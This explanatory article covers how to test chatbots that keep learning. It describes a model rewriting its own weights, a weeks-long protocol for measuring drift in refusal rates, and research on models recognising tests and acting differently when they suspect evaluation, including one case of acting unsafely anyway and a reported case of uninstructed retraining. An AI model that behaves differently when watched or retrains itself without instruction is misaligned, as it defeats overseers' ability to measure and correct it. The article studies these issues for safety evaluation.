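The conflict test needs strict scoring. Some codes changed during the access-code experiment, and Song and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it gave the new code without the old one. After one step of training on the correction, in all 72 cases the three models gave neither code. When the researchers instead replaced the old note with the new one and put it in the context, the models gave only the new code in 68 cases and both codes in the other four.

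The stored-notes baseline is included because notes already do much of what people want from updated weights. In the access-code experiment, a keyword search found the right note for all 48 questions, and the smallest model then answered every one correctly. But when Song and colleagues reworded the notes and added similar ones as decoys, the search never ranked the right note first, although it was among the top three for 47 of the 48 questions. Weight updates may also be worth having even if they don't outperform notes, for example where a device has to work offline or has little room in its context. A fair comparison uses the same information, questions and scoring for both systems, and reports the resources each one uses.

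For a preference, the tester has to see whether the chatbot makes different choices, not just whether it recalls the preference. Song and colleagues also recommend checking whether it applies the preference too widely. For example, a user who wants blunt comments on her essays may not want them when she writes about a bereavement. If several users share the weights, the tester should ask about one person's information from another person's account. The tester should also check that the chatbot stops using information after a request to delete it.

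*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a broader test called ImprintBench. Its questions come from news events, changes to open-source software, and personal histories that develop over time, and software can keep generating new ones. The questions test six abilities: acquiring a fact, updating it when it changes, working out what an indirect reference means, combining new facts with old knowledge, using a fact when it is only implicitly relevant, and recognising what the system doesn't know. In the office example, a chatbot that remembers the fifth floor might still fail to mention the stairs when the user says the lift is broken.

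The benchmark's reported results show systematic failures both in systems that look information up and in systems that train on it. This fits the results on stored memory, where chatbots often recalled a detail but didn't use it. It also suggests that moving information from notes into weights does not by itself ensure that a chatbot uses it at the right moment.

### A model that edits its own weights

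Test-time training and SEAL both use gradient descent. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead had a model change its weights by writing code, without any training. They gave Qwen3.5-27B its own weights, its marked answers to practice maths problems, and a Python workspace. In each session, the model could run itself up to 20 times, either to examine its internal states or to compare its answers with and without an edit.

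In one early session, the model noticed that its finished answers were nearly always right but that most of its answers ran out of space. It compared its internal states on 20 answers that finished and 20 that didn't. The average difference between them gave a direction, u, which it weakened by 5% in two matrices of an early layer:

W ← W − 0.05 × u uᵀ W

On 490 problems that the model had not seen, with eight answers to each, this raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%.

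Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. Their software tested each proposed edit on practice problems that the model couldn't otherwise use, and the model then decided whether to submit it. They report eight such sessions, in which the model withdrew five times and submitted an edit three times. The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, and accuracy on the 490 problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. The other two edits gained 4.0 and 0.5 points, and The Rio Times notes that the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The best result is too large to be explained by chance, even after accounting for picking the best of eight.

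Most of this improvement seems to come from finishing more answers rather than from learning new mathematics. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the 16,384-token limit. With the edit, it stopped and gave the right answer.

Fan and colleagues also say that the model in use only got better over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so each submitted edit replaced the previous one. The three edits happened to come in order of increasing size, which would happen by chance one time in six.

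Their claim that this ability emerges with scale also needs caution. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights. The 9-billion-parameter model's score on unseen problems fell from 47.5% to 0%. But each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, while the largest had at least ten, most of which ended without an edit.

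In a separate experiment, the researchers overwrote part of one layer in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model, leaving it unable to solve any of the test problems. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, after which the copy solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. This shows that the model can diagnose a fault in weights like its own, although it was repairing a copy rather than itself.

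The experiment meets only part of the definition of self-adaptation. The model chose and wrote each edit, so the system itself produced the change. But no edit carried over into the next session, and the practice problems came from the researchers instead of from the system's use.

The preprint therefore shows that a model can usefully change its own weights, which is the hardest part of self-directed updating, but it does not show that a deployed chatbot adapts this way. Fan and colleagues also instructed the model to edit itself, whereas the AI security company Irregular reported a case of uninstructed retraining in September 2026.

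The Rio Times found no independent replication by 26 November 2026. It also points out that the study measured only accuracy and whether the model finished its answers, so nobody knows whether the edits changed how often the model refuses requests or agrees with its user. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person evaluate and approve every model made by a model before anyone uses it. A product that followed this advice would be safer but would fit the definition of self-adaptation less well.

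## Designing a test that runs over weeks

A claim that a chatbot refuses less often than it did two months ago is about the whole product and covers a longer period than most experiments do. To test it, researchers have to give copies of the chatbot different experience over the same weeks and measure every copy in the same way.

### Trajectory-centred evaluation

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to measure a system's behavioural trajectory, meaning how its abilities and tendencies change over turns and sessions. Testing after every update would be ideal, but they consider this infeasible for a system that updates often and learns something different from each user. They propose instead that evaluators map the behaviours a system could develop before it is released, then forecast how a particular copy will change after release.

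Evaluators would do the mapping in a "trajectory elicitation sandbox", a controlled environment where many copies of a system go through long series of sessions in parallel. They could write the inputs in advance, have simulated users react to the system's replies, or let the system choose its own next task. Feedback could come from fixed rules, simulated people, or the system's reflection on its own work. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning so that the system didn't learn from the tests, then measure the abilities and behaviour of every copy.

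Evaluators would then use the results to train a predictive monitor. Each training example combines a system's state on one date, the interactions that followed, and the behaviour measured after them. One example might contain a chatbot's notes after two weeks, its conversations in weeks three and four, and its refusal rate at the end of week four. The monitor's forecasts should be calibrated, so that if it gives each of 100 copies a 30% chance of going wrong, about 30 of them do.

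This position paper argues for an approach but reports no experiments. No full implementation seems to have appeared since. A forum post, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, defines milestones using the paper's terms for levels of continual learning, but does not apply the paper's method.

Parts of the method already exist. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) describes a simulator that generates a user's sessions over weeks to months, including some that should leave the memory unchanged, and records the whole memory store before and after each session. *DriftGuard* (2026) compares paired runs of an agent to estimate how a memory affects the agent's next action, security and success at the task. This comparison detects drift but doesn't forecast it.

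For forecasting, Pacchiardi and colleagues cite work by Bigelow and colleagues, who predicted a language model's behaviour as evidence accumulated in its context. Forecasting over many sessions may be much harder. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, the checks used to decide whether to accept an agent's update agreed with its later results on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time.

### A protocol for one hosted chatbot

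A tester without a sandbox can apply the same idea to a single product. Suppose she suspects that a chatbot becomes less likely to refuse requests after users object to its refusals. Before collecting any data, she writes down a falsifiable hypothesis: after six weeks of conversations in which users object to refusals, the chatbot will refuse a smaller share of borderline requests in new chats than the same chatbot with its memory off. She also sets the number of users, the date of the main comparison, and the smallest difference that would matter.

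Her probes are reasonable requests that the chatbot sometimes refuses, such as explaining how burglars get past alarms or which common medicines are dangerous together. None concerns a subject the users discuss. If the chatbot has noted that a user is a locksmith, it should be more willing to explain locks to him, but that only shows it has learned a fact. Fewer refusals on unrelated subjects would show a change in its general tendency to refuse.

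*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows why the tester should choose in advance which conduct to measure. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models to alter their behaviour. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of conduct, two shifted clearly while the overall score didn't change. He then wrote new questions about those two for the main experiment, because reusing the questions that had revealed the shifts could have exaggerated them.

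The tester should also include a few probes for behaviour she doesn't expect to change. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often.

She assigns users at random to three groups, or arms, which run over the same weeks.

- Memory on, relevant experience: users make requests that the chatbot sometimes refuses, and object when it does.
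- Memory on, irrelevant experience: users have the same number of conversations, of similar length, about cooking and travel.
- Memory off: users have the same kind of conversations as in the relevant arm, but the chatbot keeps nothing between them.

The arms have to run at the same time because the developer may change the product. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested the same ChatGPT-5 model name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An update like that would reach every arm, so it should distort the differences between arms less than it would distort a before-and-after comparison.

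The memory-off arm serves the same purpose as the stateless copy in a measurement of gain. *PersistBench* (2026) used such a control for sycophancy. Turning memories off reduced sycophancy substantially but didn't eliminate it, and memory can't explain what remained.

The test includes an irrelevant arm because any earlier conversation might change the chatbot's behaviour, whatever it was about. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents handled harmful requests more safely after completing a few ordinary tasks in the same conversation. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, however, strategies drawn from ordinary programming work made an agent refuse less. The direction of the effect is hard to guess, so the tester has to measure it. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar correction by subtracting the results with neutral memories from those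 with biased ones.

| When | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Before week 1 | Runs the probes twice while the memories are empty |
| Weeks 1 to 6 | Runs each arm's conversations, and probes in new chats after weeks 2, 4 and 6 |
| Weeks 7 to 10 | Leaves the accounts idle |
| End of week 10 | Repeats the probes, wipes every store, and probes again |

Kaplan calls running the baseline twice a null test. Two samples from an unchanged chatbot should differ only by chance, so a larger difference points to a fault in the procedure. To check whether the probes can detect a real change, the tester can plant a note such as "dislikes refusals" in a few spare accounts. If the probes don't detect the note's effect, they would probably miss a natural change of the same size. For its known changes, Kaplan used sets of training advice with different shares of harmful advice.

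Each probe goes into its own new chat. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests agents similarly, checking whether a claim that an agent saved in one chat affects its answer in a later chat without access to the original conversation. All 32 combinations of model and software agreed with the user's claim more often when it had been saved. Separate chats also prevent what *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) calls carryover effects, such as one refusal making another more likely later in the same conversation.

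If the product lets users turn reasoning on and off, the tester should test it in both modes. One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, seemed unaffected by training on advice that was three-quarters harmful, as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice rose.

Finally, she saves all the replies and has them scored in one batch with replies from a frozen reference, because Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that judges become harsher over time.

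### Keeping the probes out of the memory

If the chatbot saves a note about being asked about burglar alarms, later probes will measure the effect of the testing as well as that of the conversations. Even a few such notes could matter, since *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* found that a small share of biased memories can have almost the full effect.

The cleanest solution is to copy the whole system, probe the copy, and discard it, but this requires control of the software. Another option is to make the store read-only, as Tablan and colleagues did when they had models read each other's notes. The models could search the store, but the software blocked new notes and skipped the reflection step that normally followed each task.

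On a hosted product, a temporary chat that reads the memory without updating it comes close to this. If the product has no such mode, the tester can use each account for one round of probes and retire it. Probing after weeks 2, 4 and 6 requires three sets of accounts in each arm, and the baseline can come from separate new accounts. Deleting the probe chats afterwards is less reliable, because notes made from them may stay in memory.

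Whichever method she uses, she should leave some accounts in each arm unprobed until week 6. If these accounts behave like the others, the earlier probes probably had little effect.

### Working through the results

The percentages in this table are invented. They show how often the chatbot refuses the borderline requests.

| Arm | Start | Week 6 | Week 10 | After the wipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
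| Memory on, relevant experience | 20% | 12% | 13% | 17% |
| Memory on, irrelevant experience | 20% | 16% | 16% | 18% |
| Memory off | 20% | 18% | 18% | 18% |

By week 6, refusals have fallen by 8 percentage points with relevant experience and by 2 points with memory off. The chatbot in the memory-off arm kept nothing, so its fall must have some other cause, such as a developer's update or chance. Subtracting it leaves 6 points to explain:

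(20 − 12) − (20 − 18) = 6

In the arm with irrelevant experience, refusals fall by 4 points, which is 2 more than with memory off. So about 2 of the 6 points seem to come from having stored conversations of any kind, and the other 4 from the content of the relevant conversations. Without this arm, the tester would have attributed all 6 points to the users' objections.

After four idle weeks, the relevant arm's refusal rate is still 5 points below the memory-off arm's, so the change outlasts the conversations that caused it. Wiping the stored memory then raises the rate from 13% to 17%, which means most of the remaining change depended on that memory. The 1-point gap that is left could be due to chance or to something the wipe didn't reach.

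The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) says that repeated probes can support a claim about behaviour, but a claim of recovery also needs a way to reverse the change and tests for what remains. It notes that a changed behaviour can stay hidden until a suitable context triggers it. After the wipe, the tester should therefore also try some requests that resemble the users' original arguments.

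### How many probes and users

Suppose the smallest change worth detecting is a rise from 10% to 15%, for instance in how often a chatbot abandons a correct answer under pressure. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent probes she needs in each arm is

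n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.10 and 0.15, n is about 683.

But probes of one user's chatbot aren't independent, because the same stored notes can influence all of them. Let ρ be the correlation between results from the same user, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With m probes per user, the tester needs more probes by a factor of

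1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 probes per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so she needs about 1,330 probes in each arm. That takes 67 users per arm, or 201 in all. The table shows other ways to reach the same power with this correlation.

| Probes per user | Probes per arm | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 820 | 164 |
| 20 | about 1,330 | 67 |
| 50 | about 2,360 | 48 |

Adding probes for the same users helps less and less. At a correlation of 0.05, she needs at least 35 users per arm, however many probes she sends. That correlation is an assumption, so she should estimate it in a small trial first.

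With 67 users and 20 probes each, the invented results have these approximate 95% intervals:

- relevant experience against memory off: 6 points, ± 3.8
- relevant against irrelevant experience: 4 points, ± 3.7
- irrelevant experience against memory off: 2 points, ± 4.0
- what remains after the wipe: 1 point, ± 4.0

The overall effect of memory is fairly clear, but the difference between relevant and irrelevant experience is not. If the true rates were 12% and 16%, a test of this size would detect the difference only about 57% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 115 users per arm. By the last interval, as many as 5 points could have remained after the wipe, so the tester can't report a full recovery. Kaplan recommends giving a bound like this whenever a test finds no change.

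The choice of questions also adds uncertainty. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question on two of his tests, but counted each question, not each version, as an independent unit because a model tends to answer the versions alike. If every user's chatbot gets the same 20 questions, the result may not hold for other questions. Drawing each user's questions from a pool of several hundred would make the result more general. Most of the noise in Kaplan's measurements came from the models' variability, not the AI judge, so more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

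Repeated testing also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the tester compares two arms every week for six weeks, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

Repeated results from the same accounts tend to be similar, so the real figure would be somewhat lower. The simplest remedy is to choose one main comparison in advance, in this case relevant experience against memory off at week 6. If she wants to be able to draw a conclusion from any of six comparisons, she can test each at a significance level of 0.05/6, or about 0.8%, but this takes about 54% more probes.

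### Simulated and real users

Recruiting 201 people for ten weeks is expensive, so most tests of this kind would use another language model to play the users. The tester can then run the same simulated person in all three arms, so that differences between people don't affect the comparison. A simulated user that follows a fixed script sends identical messages in each arm but can't respond to what the chatbot says, while if it reacts freely, the conversations soon diverge. Pacchiardi and colleagues want both kinds of input, because reactions create a feedback loop that makes the system's path more complicated and harder to predict.

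In this test, users' complaints are supposed to cause the change, and simulated users may not complain the way real people do. Simulated users could also get through six weeks of conversations in a day, but ChatGPT's background process revises notes as time passes, so such a short test might miss its effects.

Real users give realistic feedback, but each can be in only one arm, and some will drop out. If people who dislike refusals leave the memory-off arm sooner than the other arms, the remaining users will no longer be comparable across arms. The tester can reduce this problem by probing the accounts of people who left and counting them in their original arm. Ideally, the tester should look for an effect with simulated users first and then check it with real ones.

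### Small differences and separate end states

A forecast is possible only if similar chatbots with similar experience stay similar. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that learning systems may be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences grow until prediction fails. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains the standard measure of this growth, the Lyapunov exponent Λ. If Λ is positive, a small difference δ reaches full size after about

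ln(1/δ) / Λ steps

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports that small differences grew at an exponential rate of 0.091 per step in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model set up to take back a blend of possible tokens instead of one chosen token. At that rate, a difference of one part in a million reaches full size after about 152 steps. Knowing the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend this only to about 228 steps. The most probable token at each step still followed the same seven-token cycle, so a model can be chaotic internally without its text showing it.

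*Chaos in reason* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning. A tiny change to a model's internal state had no visible effect at first, but once the changed and unchanged runs chose different tokens, they diverged quickly. Because text consists of separate tokens, the study couldn't give a robust overall exponent for the rate of divergence. The experiments covered only single runs, so they don't show whether weeks of stored memory behave chaotically.

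A tester can check whether forecasts for individual users are feasible by giving pairs of accounts the same script. Random sampling will make the two conversations in each pair differ slightly. If the two accounts in a pair end up no more alike than any two accounts in the same arm, such forecasts are unlikely to be accurate, though the average for the arm may still be predictable.

A chatbot may also settle into one of several lasting patterns, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call attractors. For example, a chatbot that saves a note that a user dislikes refusals may then refuse him less often. If he welcomes the change, it may save more notes like the first. Another user's chatbot might never save such a note.

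An average refusal rate would hide a split between chatbots that still refuse some requests and chatbots that refuse none. In the invented results, a rate of 12% could mean that every chatbot refuses 12% of requests, or that 60% of the chatbots still refuse 20% and the rest refuse nothing. With 20 probes per chatbot, about 5 of the 67 chatbots would refuse nothing if all had the same rate, compared with about 27 if they were split, so the tester should look at each user's results separately. The split would also raise the correlation between one user's probes to about 0.09, which would make the planned sample too small.

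Rare end states are harder to find. If none of the 67 chatbots goes badly wrong, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 4%, which would affect many people if the product were popular. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* found that agents' failures to retain what they had learned were concentrated in a few of their update paths.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers could design systems to avoid these problems. They describe a "contractive" update rule, which makes copies that start out different become more alike as they go through the same experience. If each session halved the difference, a 16-point gap would shrink to 1 point after four sessions. But the effects of early experience would fade in the same way. They also suggest limiting how much experience a system can accumulate, or pausing and reversing its learning when forecasts become unreliable.

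### Chatbots that recognise tests

A chatbot that recognises a probe may not behave as it would with a user. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of 413 tests from records of 333 real uses. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, where 0.5 is guessing. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. This shows that models can recognise many tests when asked, but not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or change their behaviour as a result.

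Evidence is mixed on whether models act more safely when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, visible reasoning suggested that models suspected a test in 19% of hazardous single-turn tasks and 6% of hazardous tasks in which they kept acting on new feedback. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it didn't. The suspicion may not have caused the caution, since some scenarios may have looked both more artificial and more dangerous. In one episode, the model noted that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but carried out the instruction anyway.

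Counting such remarks also misses suspicions that a model doesn't write down. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few remarks in its own tests and treats the count as a lower bound. Kaplan found that his most test-like probes shifted at least as much as the others, but he couldn't rule out that recognition had affected his results.

If chatbots in all the arms recognise the probes equally often, the test will tend to underestimate a real effect. For example, if a chatbot recognises half of the probes and shows its new conduct only on the others, a true fall of 12 points will look like 6. The problem is worse if only the chatbots with memory learn to recognise the probes, as CodeBot did in the Oxford example. They might then behave cautiously whenever the tester measures them, which would make the arms look alike. This is another reason to keep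 the probes out of the memory.

The tester can make her probes less obvious by writing them like ordinary user messages. She can also ask a separate copy of the model to tell the probes from real messages, and she can then rewrite any it identifies. Li and colleagues found that a question that brings out this ability in one model can be almost useless with another, so she should try several wordings of the question she asks the copy.

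### Replies to critics

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that existing filters on a system's output are not enough, because a system that keeps learning may develop behaviour that the filters miss or catch too late. They would keep filters for things that learning doesn't affect, such as toxic language, and add public reporting channels like those for the side effects of medicines.

Another objection is that evaluators already explore possible behaviour before release, by fine-tuning models and trying to make them misbehave. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar, but argue that this work doesn't account for what a particular copy will go through in use. They also reject the suggestion that methods from older research on online learning are enough, because those methods rely on full tests after every step, which are practical only for a few well-defined tasks.

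Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that users already build new agents around existing models in ways that nobody can test fully in advance. They regard this as part of the same problem, because such agents also learn from experience.

The objection that general-purpose learning systems can't avoid chaos and multiple end states is harder to answer. The reply is that this may be true, but only evidence can show it, and the proposed tests would supply some. That is a good reason to start testing. But no such test can rule these problems out, so even a successful programme would produce warnings and risk estimates without guaranteeing safety.

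### What outsiders can do

A tester with ordinary accounts can carry out most of this protocol. She doesn't need to know which version of the model is running, or whether the company gives different versions to different accounts, because random assignment spreads those differences across the arms. If new chats differ between the relevant arm and the memory-off arm by more than chance would explain, she has good evidence that experience changed the chatbot through whatever the memory setting controls.

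Finding where the change is stored is harder. If the change survives the wipe, she can't tell by chatting whether it is in a leftover part of the store or in weights specific to that account. She also has to trust that "memory off" prevents the chatbot from using its past. If some information gets through, the arms will look more alike and she will underestimate the effect.

The protocol would also miss the effect of learning if the company's system combines what it learns from all its users in one set of weights. Refusals would then fall in every arm, including the one with memory off, so the subtraction would remove the effect.

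| Additional access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Version history | Checking whether a change coincided with a developer's update |
| Memory logs | Seeing which notes the software wrote and retrieved, and when |
| The store itself | Copying, swapping and restoring it, and confirming that a wipe worked |
| Control over retrieval | Withholding a memory from randomly chosen chats to estimate its effect, the approach taken in *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) |
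| Weights and internal states | Looking for a change directly, including one that doesn't show in the answers |

In Kaplan's experiment, internal access revealed a drift that hardly showed in the reasoning model's answers. Readings of the model's internal state changed steadily as the harmful share of its training increased. Someone without internal access could have found the same drift by turning reasoning off, but only if the product offered that setting.

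The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that regulators would learn little from a single audit of a system that keeps learning. Auditors would need continuing access to its training data, updates and current weights. The Initiative suggests requiring companies to log what a deployed model learns and to re-evaluate it automatically if it drifts too far from the version that evaluators tested. It acknowledges that none of these proposals is fully developed.
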